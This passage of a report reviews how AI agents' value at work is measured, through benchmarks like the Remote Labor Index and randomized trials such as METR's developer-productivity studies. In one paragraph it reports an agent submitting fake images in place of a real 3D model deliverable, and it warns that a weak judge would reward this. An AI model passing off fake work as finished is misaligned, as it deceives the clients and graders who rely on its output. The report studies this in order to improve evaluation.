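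Faulty tests could produce part of the same pattern. If an assignment has 50 tests and each has a 3% chance of rejecting correct work, only about 22% of perfect solutions (0.97⁵⁰) would pass them all. An all-or-nothing score magnifies errors in the tests as much as errors by the agent, so the tests behind the completion rate need an audit like the ones OpenAI carried out on SWE-bench. The simulated colleagues are another source of doubt, since one language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all of them. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test of office work, warns that its own simulated coworkers may be more cooperative or patient than people. If so, real colleagues would make the agent's job harder.

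Leading agents sometimes score well above zero even under a strict pass mark. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated nine-hour workdays in which an agent handles routine duties and a project that depends on colleagues. The agent passes a day only if it completes every required duty and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. ORGWorld involves general office work rather than thousands of lines of new code, so its higher pass rates don't contradict SWE-CoWork. They show that some agents can now keep track of many obligations through a whole simulated day.

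Which score matters more depends on how people use the agent. A team that plans to review and finish the work can benefit from an agent that gets 63% of the tests to pass. The completion rate matters more to a manager who wants to hand over the assignment and not look at it again.

### Would a client accept the work?

Outside software, there is often no test to run, so people have to judge the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for customers. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

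For each project, the agent receives the original brief and the client's files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the agent's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

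In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, equivalent to about six projects. Many failures were obvious. Evaluators found incomplete work in 35.7% of deliverables and damaged or unusable files in 17.6%, and one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3%, which would be about 99 of the 240 projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two leaders in SWE-CoWork, each scored about 21%. This is a very large improvement on a test that many people had taken as proof of how little agents could do. It also weakens the claim that agents improve only on tasks a program can grade.

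Part of the rise came from changes around the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update from July, explains how Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, had added a second agent that acts as the client. This agent opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it accepts the result or the money runs out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other models $50. The improvement is real, because a customer can use a reviewing agent too.

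The same report adds that the length of a project was a poor guide to its difficulty for agents. Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is usually true in programming. A buyer may therefore learn little from a horizon measured on software about an agent's chances with a floor plan or a video.

The evaluators' judgments will need closer study as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in 2025. But high agreement is expected when almost everything fails, since two people who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. With an automation rate near 40%, there are many more close calls, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex. The index also lacks a baseline like METR's 47 human fixes.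 If a second professional did the same projects, evaluators would probably reject some of that work too, so 100% is an unrealistic standard for a competent freelancer.

### Expert graders in GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, also uses human graders to judge finished work, but they come from the occupation being tested. An experienced professional writes a task based on real work and supplies a solution. Other professionals then compare that solution with the model's, without being told which is which, and decide whether one is better or they are equally good. The main result is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

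This approach lets the graders notice professional errors that a general evaluator might miss, and hiding the labels limits any prejudice against AI. But winning a comparison is not quite the same as being accepted by a client, since a model can beat weak human work or lose with work that a client would have happily paid for.

Mazeika and colleagues note that models were already near human parity on GDPval in 2025, when no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the projects in their Remote Labor Index. People graded the work in both benchmarks, so human grading alone can't explain such different results. GDPval consists of self-contained professional tasks in areas where models are strong, such as writing and administration, while the Remote Labor Index consists of entire projects, which often include drawings, sound or video. A buyer should therefore check which jobs a benchmark includes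 before checking who graded the work.

### Practicing for the job-like tests

Developers can train toward these benchmarks too. Once a release announcement quotes the Remote Labor Index, it becomes a headline benchmark, and developers have the same commercial reasons to raise their scores on it. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private, which makes them hard for a model to memorize, but a developer could still buy similar ones. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, or roughly $22,500 for the 550 projects they first collected, so an AI company could easily afford thousands of projects.

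The time needed for grading is a more serious obstacle. Three evaluators graded each deliverable, spending an average of 11.4 minutes each. At that rate, one round of training on 1,000 projects, with eight attempts at each, would require about 4,600 hours of grading. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use a language model as the judge, but the July update suggests that current judges aren't good enough. 新智元 reports that an automatic judge, which the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models, overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. If a judge missed this deception during training, the agent would be rewarded for it.

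SWE-CoWork needs no human graders, and Cornelißen reports that its code and data are public, so other researchers can easily check it and developers can easily turn it into a training environment. Some of that training would be useful, because an agent that learned to follow up on unanswered questions would be a better colleague anywhere. But the agent might also learn how one language model behaves when it plays 26 people, such as which phrasing gets it to reveal information soonest, and this would raise the agent's score without making it more helpful in a real office.

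One way to look for such habits is to test agents on work their developers haven't had a chance to train them on. Epoch AI has done something like this with its own employees' regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) names training to the benchmark as one of several reasons why scores run ahead of economic impact, and compares it to teaching a student to the SAT. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded agents by the standards they apply to colleagues, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met its standard for an employee.

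That doesn't show that Anthropic overfitted Fable 5.2 to the Remote Labor Index, because Epoch AI uses different tasks and a different pass mark. A closer comparison would test Fable 5.2 and its rivals on newly commissioned freelance projects of the same kinds and at similar prices, with the same evaluators. If Fable 5.2's score fell unusually far, that would suggest leaked projects or repeated selection on the original set. Detecting practice with the format would also require work that the index leaves out, such as projects where the client answers questions and changes the brief halfway through.

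## Running randomized trials of AI tools at work

The graders at Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index judge what an agent delivers when it works alone. At work, people more often share a task with the agent by writing the request, checking the result and fixing mistakes. A company can't tell whether this saves time by comparing employees who use AI with those who don't, because those who chose to use it may already have been faster. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the tool, or which tasks people may use it for. Any differences between the groups in skill, motivation or difficulty of the work are then due to chance, and researchers can calculate how much chance would plausibly affect the results.

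### Choices in designing a trial

Researchers can randomize people or tasks. Giving the tool to a random half of the people shows its effect on their whole job, including which tasks they take on. But programmers differ greatly in speed, and in a small trial most of the fast ones may end up in the same group. If researchers randomize tasks instead, each person does some with AI and some without, so differences between people cancel out.

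Suppose that n people each do m tasks, half of all the work gets AI, and AI has the same effect on everyone. Let σₚ be the spread in speed between people and σₜ the spread between tasks, both as standard deviations of the logarithm of completion time. The standard error of the estimated effect is then about

2 × √((σₚ² + σₜ²/m) / n) if researchers randomize people, and

2 × σₜ / √(n × m) if they randomize tasks.

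With 16 people doing 15 tasks each, σₚ = 0.5 and σₜ = 0.8, the standard error is 0.27 if the trial randomizes people and 0.10 if it randomizes tasks. To be statistically significant, the measured time saving would need to be about 41% in a trial that randomized people, but only 18% in one that randomized tasks.

Researchers must also decide whether to assign tasks or let participants bring their own. Assigned tasks make results easy to compare, but they may resemble benchmark problems more than real work. Tasks from participants' own work are realistic, but participants choose which ones enter the trial.

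Time is a clear measure if researchers define each task before randomly assigning whether the person may use AI. Counts of output, such as lines of code or pull requests, can rise because the code gets wordier or because someone splits one change into two. Time can also mislead, because AI can change which tasks people choose to do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ substantially. Suppose AI makes it ten times faster to build a data dashboard. A programmer who never used to build dashboards may now build five a week, but if nobody thought them worth building by hand, her work hasn't become ten times as valuable.

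An employer may care about something other than speed or output. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test. Scores did not fall among developers who asked the AI for explanations instead of handing the work over to it.

### Early trials that found gains

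In 2023, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Those who had the AI assistant GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. A year later, Paradis and colleagues found a 21% time saving in a trial inside a company, again on an artificial task.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doubt that such results reveal much about ordinary programming. They note that the developers in the server trial could see the tests their program had to pass. Most software work is very different from writing a basic server, and models have probably trained on many similar servers. It isn't surprising that AI did well on a task so similar to an easy benchmark problem.

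Studies of ordinary work also found gains of 14% to 51%. They include field experiments at three companies, in which developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests. Other studies counted lines of code or commits. The gains may well have been real, but these counts alone aren't proof, because Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise all of them without more work getting done.

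### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to use real tasks and a measure that wordier code couldn't inflate. They recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

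1. The developer listed real issues from the project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. If so, any AI tool was acceptable, or none. If not, the developer could still use a search engine but no generative AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted a pull request.
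4. Another programmer on the project usually reviewed the change, and the developer made any corrections the reviewer asked for.
5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

One issue came from stdlib-js, the JavaScript library that METR also used in its first review of agents' changes. A function for splitting text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. For tasks like this, developers allowed to use AI mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet as the model.

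The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1.

In a simple comparison, tasks took 34% longer when developers could use AI. But those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts made before the coin flip. After correcting for this, Becker and colleagues found a 19% increase in time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

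The result matched none of the forecasts, including those the researchers had collected from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts. Afterward, the researchers asked the developers how much they thought AI had changed their speed. The table applies each forecast and estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
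| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterward | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones; their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down, and completing the tasks barely changed their minds. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be one reason it felt faster.

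This gap makes surveys hard to interpret. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of these gains.

### Where the extra time may have come from

The developers could always decide not to use AI, so a tool that failed on some tasks didn't have to slow them down. They could have saved it for the tasks where it worked. Too much optimism about AI is therefore a natural suspect, and it is one of the five causes for which Becker and colleagues found evidence. The other four were:

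- the developers' familiarity with the code, since the slowdown was greater on issues they knew more about;
- the size and age of the projects, because developers said AI does worse in large, complex codebases;
- unreliable output, of which developers accepted less than 44%, and which most of them said needed major changes;
- unwritten knowledge about the project, which the developers had and the AI didn't use.

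The unreliable output fits METR's later review of agents' attempts at issues from the trial's projects. In that review, even changes that passed the tests needed more work before they could be merged.

Becker and colleagues labeled developers' activity in 74 usable screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took 4%. On a task that grew from 100 to 119 minutes, that would be roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and cleanup and five of waiting, so slow responses explain little of the delay by themselves.

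The researchers considered 21 possible causes. They found mixed evidence, or none, for ten and evidence against six. They warn that the trial was too small to test each cause properly, so the list is better read as a set of possibilities to investigate.

### Objections to the trial

Randomizing 246 tasks made the result fairly precise for the 16 developers in the trial, but they represent only a small part of the profession. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, estimates what repeated trials might find if AI's effects varied as much as treatment effects do in medicine and economics. The results could range from −55% to +193%, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI slowed these developers down on these tasks, but weak evidence about other programmers.

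Another objection is that the developers hadn't mastered Cursor. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reply that AI slowed the experienced Cursor users by a similar amount, and that they saw no clear improvement during the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with the tool. These comparisons involve only a handful of people and don't show what would happen after several hundred hours.

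Some developers in the trial said they used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but the slowdown was similar for those who used it normally. A check of 54 recordings found only three cases of someone using AI when it wasn't allowed. The developers reported their own working times, but the slowdown was similar with other measures of time.

The evidence is mixed on whether the developers were slower because AI led them to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, but the quality of their pull requests seemed similar, and they spent nearly the same time on them after review. Developers who said that AI had led them to widen a task also saw less slowdown, whereas this explanation predicts more.

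Becker and colleagues largely accept two other objections, that AI could save substantial time in new, small projects or in code the programmer doesn't know, and that better models might speed up even these experts. They tested the second next.

### A second trial that developers tried to avoid

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and less mature projects. They supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR again randomized tasks by coin flip, but cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February.

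| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows a speed-up. The evidence for a change between the two trials is stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19 in the first trial and 0.82 for the developers who returned for the second, a drop of 31%. If the two estimates were independent, a 95% interval for this drop would run from about 5% to 50%. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may have been the ones who worked best with AI.

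The new developers' result is also weak evidence against METR's explanation of the first trial. If large, old projects had caused much of the slowdown, the new group should have gained more than the returning one, but it seems to have gained less. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

METR (2026) judged that the data gave an unreliable picture of AI's effect, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join a trial that barred AI from half of their tasks. One said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably made developers even less willing to join or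 to submit such tasks.

The measurements had flaws too. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Others said they wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

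METR concluded that its figures probably understate the speed-up. It also believed, based on conversations with participants, that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered the new data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### How withheld tasks shrink the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. With AI, four of them take one hour each, and the other six still take 3.8 hours each. The developer dreads doing the first four by hand, so she keeps some or all of them out of the trial.

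| Tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Saving the trial would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 26.8 | 33% |
| Six ordinary, one suitable | 28 | 23.8 | 15% |
| Six ordinary | 24 | 22.8 | 5% |

Even if AI would save a developer a third of her time, a trial could measure a saving of as little as 5% because of which tasks she chooses to submit. Random assignment can't correct this, because it only decides whether she may use AI on the tasks she submits. Recruiting more developers who choose tasks the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

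Let w be the share of working hours (as measured without AI) that the developers withhold. The true saving is then

(1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks.

For METR's new developers, the saving on submitted tasks was about 4%. If the withheld tasks made up 20% of their work and AI halved the time for those, the true saving would be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%. Even if AI did the withheld tasks in no time, the saving would be about 23%. METR likewise says that selection seemed to affect a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the error. However, this calculation excludes people who refused to take part, and they may have gained the most from AI.

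Some evidence suggests that developers can tell which tasks suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. So AI probably helps more than average with the tasks that developers were most tempted to hold back. The estimated reduction for the developer who gained the most was 25%, though the highest of 57 estimates is probably partly due to luck.

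### Giving everyone AI and comparing models

Trials can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI and randomizing which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

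People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design also avoids two problems from the second trial. Participants can't withhold tasks, and what they do while the agent is running matters less because researchers count only their active time.

This tests the value of a better model more directly than comparing AI with no AI does, because most developers considering an upgrade already have an agent. But it was a pilot with one task, and METR published it as a research note with less review than its main studies. The ratio also depends on the result the groups had to match. If that result had been easier to match than Opus 4.6's, the two groups might have taken about equally long, and if it had been harder, the older model might not have been able to match it at all.

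The task suits agents unusually well because a script's running time measures success exactly and the agent can check it after every change. This makes the task similar to a benchmark, and the gain could be much smaller in ordinary work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that developers' merge rates barely changed when an export-control order suspended Fable 5 that June.

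A larger set of fixed tasks would better measure how much time AI saves. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests about 50 tasks that would each take about an hour with AI, such as writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might have taken 80 hours in 2022. Researchers would estimate the time without AI only once, then pay people to repeat the tasks with each new model, at about $10,000 per round. Work that requires rare expertise could cost ten times as much. The estimate of the time without AI would be the weak point, since it would soon be hard to find skilled people willing to do 80 hours of work by hand.

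### More research projects but no more papers

One trial followed social scientists for long enough to see finished work. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 7, 2026), researchers who got the coding agent Claude Code started 14% more projects over six months than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers than that group.

The details come from two news reports, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) and *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026). The trial began in March with 960 researchers in the United States and Canada who did quantitative work and didn't regularly use coding agents. Two months of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code, went to 400 of them, and the other 560 were the control group. The study team randomized whole university departments, which makes it less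 likely that someone in the control group would pick up the tool from a colleague. They also registered in advance which outcomes they would analyze.

The estimated effect on papers was +3.5%, with a 95% interval from −6.4% to +14.5%, which is compatible with either no effect or a useful one. If coding takes up 20% of the work on a paper and the agent doubles the speed of coding, each paper takes 10% less time, so a researcher could eventually finish about 11% more papers. The trial could easily have missed a gain of that size. Six months is also a short time to start and finish a study and submit the paper.

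Free access seems to have increased AI use in tasks that weren't the main bottleneck. Anthropic reports that 34% of the researchers with free access used AI for cleaning data, compared with 25% of the control group, and that they also used it more for analysis and for checking whether results held under other assumptions. The two groups hardly differed in how they came up with ideas or designed studies, according to 송. Among researchers who didn't use coding agents, 56% said that getting data held them back at least moderately, compared with 49% for writing and 34% for cleaning data and coding. More than half of those with free access found coding faster or easier, but only 6% said they had gained time to think or write.

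Among people who spent more time coding than writing before the trial, those who got Claude Code produced 23.6% more papers. This supports the idea of a bottleneck, since an agent should help most where coding takes up the most time. However, the researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance, and dividing a sample in enough ways will eventually produce a group with a large effect by chance.

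The trial also shows how a comparison without randomization can overstate the benefit of an AI tool. Its researchers separately followed 248 social scientists who had already chosen to use coding agents. These early adopters started 24% more projects and submitted or posted 27% more papers than the control group, and an AI grader gave their papers higher marks. The effect on the number of papers was much smaller in the randomized groups, which suggests that productive researchers adopt new tools sooner, though the early adopters had also had longer to learn how to use them.

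The participants reported their own projects and papers, and people who have just received a free tool may be more likely to count a vague idea as a project. MIT's Sloan School of Management paid for the study, and Anthropic supplied the subscriptions. One of the three authors works for Anthropic, and another took a paid position there during the study, but Anthropic sells coding agents and probably would not have wanted a null result on papers.

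By the six-month survey, 27% of the control group were using coding agents regularly, compared with 46% of the group given free access. The trial was therefore partly comparing agent users with other agent users, which would make any effect look smaller. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, based on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, describes this as a common problem. The AI systems, the users' skills and what people do without the assigned tool can all change before a trial ends.

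### How scores can rise while work slows down

Benchmark scores were rising quickly when METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed work down. Becker and colleagues take this as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. But a tool can waste time even if its score is accurate, because the benchmark doesn't measure the hours people spend writing prompts and checking output.

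Suppose that a task takes h minutes by hand, and that asking an agent, waiting for it and checking its work takes c minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the developer starts again by hand when it fails, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × h.

The agent saves time on average only if p > c/h, where p is the chance that it succeeds, c is the time spent using it, and h is the time the task takes by hand. An expert who knows the code well has a small h, so the agent must succeed more often to be worth using. This may explain why AI could slow down the developers in METR's trial and still help a newcomer to the same project.

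If h is 60 minutes and c is 30, the agent has to succeed more than half the time to save time. In METR's review of SWE-bench fixes, models' average success rate was about 58% with the automated grader and 33% with maintainers after the adjustment for strict reviewing. A developer who relied on the first figure would expect the task to take 55 minutes. At the second figure, it would take 70 minutes, 17% longer than by hand. Overstated success rates could therefore lead developers to expect a time saving when they would actually lose time, though no one has shown that this happened in the trial. Real developers can also salvage parts of a failed attempt, which reduces the time lost.

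By the same arithmetic, the result could reverse without any change in how people work. With a success rate of 80%, the expected time falls to 42 minutes, a saving of 30%. The models in the first trial date from early 2025, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe fast progress since then. The 19% slowdown shows that models with good scores can still slow people down, but it doesn't measure the effect of today's agents.

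None of these trials tested whether training toward benchmarks caused the slowdown. It could have been just as large if the developers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had never looked at SWE-bench. Researchers could test this by adapting METR's fixed-task design. They would choose two models with equal scores on a headline benchmark but different scores on newer tests that neither developer had targeted, then randomly assign people to use one or the other. If people worked faster with the model that did better on the newer tests, equal headline scores would not mean the models were equally useful at work.

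## Reading records of real software work

GitHub and similar systems store the date and author of every commit, pull request, review and release. Researchers can use these records to study work that thousands of developers chose for themselves over many months, and to follow a change after its author has finished writing it. A trial with a few dozen people can't cover work on that scale, and its participants know that someone is timing them.

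These records seldom show how many hours a task took, so researchers have to choose other measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, although a single study typically used about five. Positive results were more common in people's opinions of their own productivity than in objective or statistically tested findings. Records don't rely on opinion, but nobody assigned the AI tools at random, so researchers need another way to separate a tool's effect from differences between people who use it and people who don't.

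### Difference-in-differences

The usual method compares changes over time rather than levels. Suppose one group of developers starts using an agent in March and another group doesn't. The table shows how many pull requests each group merges per week.

| Group | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using the agent | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Did not | 15 | 18 | +3 |

Comparing the groups in April would credit the agent with 10 extra pull requests, but the first group was already ahead in February. Comparing the first group with its own past would give 8, but the other group also grew, perhaps because a holiday had slowed everyone down in February. Difference-in-differences removes both distortions:

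effect = (28 − 20) − (18 − 15) = 5.

The calculation assumes that without the agent the first group would also have gained three pull requests, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. It would fail if those developers adopted the agent because a busy project was about to begin. The estimate also depends on whether researchers expect equal changes in numbers or in percentages. The second group's pull requests grew by 20%, and the same growth would have taken the first group to 24, leaving an effect of 4.

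Nobody can observe what the first group would have done without the agent, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the first group started using it. They can also repeat the calculation for a date when nothing happened, which should give a result near zero. When people start at different times, researchers use a "staggered" version of the method, in which they line up the records by each person's starting date and use colleagues whose AI use didn't change as the comparison.

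### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Most studies of this kind compare developers who use AI with developers who don't. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) asked whether people who already have an agent benefit from a model with a higher benchmark score.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had to withdraw it from all customers on June 12 under a US export-control directive. Until access returned on July 1, most Fable 5 users used Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which made the comparison possible. The developers didn't choose when to switch, so the change wasn't a response to how their work was going. Fable 5 had solved 80.0% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.8 had solved 69.2%, a gap of 10.8 points.

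Hua identified the models from public pull requests on GitHub. Anthropic's agent Claude Code can add a line to a pull request's description crediting the model it used, and some developers leave that line in. The study followed 297 developers who had credited Fable 5 during its first three days and 8,908 who had credited Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The table shows how often the first group's Claude-credited pull requests credited Fable 5.

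| Period | Dates in 2026 | Share naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | June 9–12 | 82.3% |
| Suspension | June 15–30 | 0.9% |
| Return | July 2–15 | 26.9% |

The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua estimated the effect with the equation

Y = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε.

Y is 1 if a pull request merged in time and 0 if it didn't. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, γₜ for anything that affected everyone on a given day, and ε for the remaining variation. P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests before the release, during the first release and after the return. The suspension is the baseline, so the average of β₁ and β₃ is the effect of having access to Fable 5.

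Access raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before the release, when nobody had Fable 5 either. That difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the estimated effect of access.

Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026, comparing the same developers' pull requests from the week before and the week after each release. The sample covered 1,208 switches and 15,442 pull requests. The merge rate changed by an average of −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. With a sixth upgrade included, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The newer models' pull requests failed automated checks about as often as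 before.

Comparing merge rates across all pull requests gives a misleading answer. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, 91.7% of pull requests naming Opus 4.8 merged within a week, compared with 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. A leaderboard built on these figures would rank Opus 4.8, the weaker model, first. When Hua compared pull requests only within the same developer and project, the lead shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

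### How far the merge rate could rise

Hua concludes that the benchmark gains did not lead to more finished work. But the merge rate had little room to improve. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days. A perfect model could have added only 5.5 points, which is 5.8% more merged work from the same number of attempts. The rate could not rise for 83.8% of these developers, because all their pull requests had merged.

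The benchmark scores suggest how large a rise to look for. Fable 5 failed 20.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, so the better model removed 35% of the failures. Suppose that it would also rescue 35% of the pull requests that didn't merge. During the suspension, 8.2% of everything the Fable 5 users submitted failed to merge within a week, so using Fable 5 for all of it would have raised the merge rate by

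0.35 × 8.2 ≈ 2.9 points.

Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything when they had access to it. Averaged over the two periods of access, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was 54 points higher than during the suspension, which lowers the expected rise to about 1.6 points. Hua measured a rise of 1.4 points, which is close to what full carry-over from the benchmark would produce, but the interval is wide enough that the result fits no carry-over equally well.

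The same calculation is a stricter test of the upgrades, where all the pull requests in the "after" group named the new model. The table's expected rise is the share of benchmark failures that the new model removed, multiplied by the 5.5 points of available room.

| Upgrade | SWE-bench Pro score | Expected rise in merge rate | Measured change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 53.4% to 64.3% | +1.3 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
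| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 64.3% to 69.2% | +0.8 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 69.2% to 79.2% | +1.8 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 79.2% to 89.9% | +2.8 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 63.2% to 81.3% | +2.7 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| Weighted average | | +1.5 | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

The expected average rise of 1.5 points is above the whole measured interval, so merging did not improve as much as the scores implied. The result mostly holds in a comparison with developers who didn't switch, which gives −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9). But if each developer counts equally, the interval runs from −2.5 to +2.5, which includes the expected rise.

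This test assumes that pull requests fail to merge because the model wasn't good enough. Developers also drop changes when their plans shift, and a better model wouldn't get those merged. Some of the later gains in SWE-bench Pro scores may also not reflect greater skill. If about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated, at least 19.9 of Opus 5.5's 89.9 points came from broken tasks.

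Hua knew about the ceiling and examined outcomes with more room to improve. About three-quarters of pull requests merged within an hour, and that share didn't change with access to Fable 5 or after the upgrades. The merge rate also didn't clearly improve among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before an upgrade. Weekly merged work has no ceiling, but its interval still includes a 10% gain, which many companies would pay for.

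None of these measures includes the developer's time. If a better model halves the time needed for a pull request and the developer spends the saved time on design, the merge rate stays the same. In METR's fixed-task pilot, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, but Hua's data could miss such a benefit.

### Who merged the work, and which work it was

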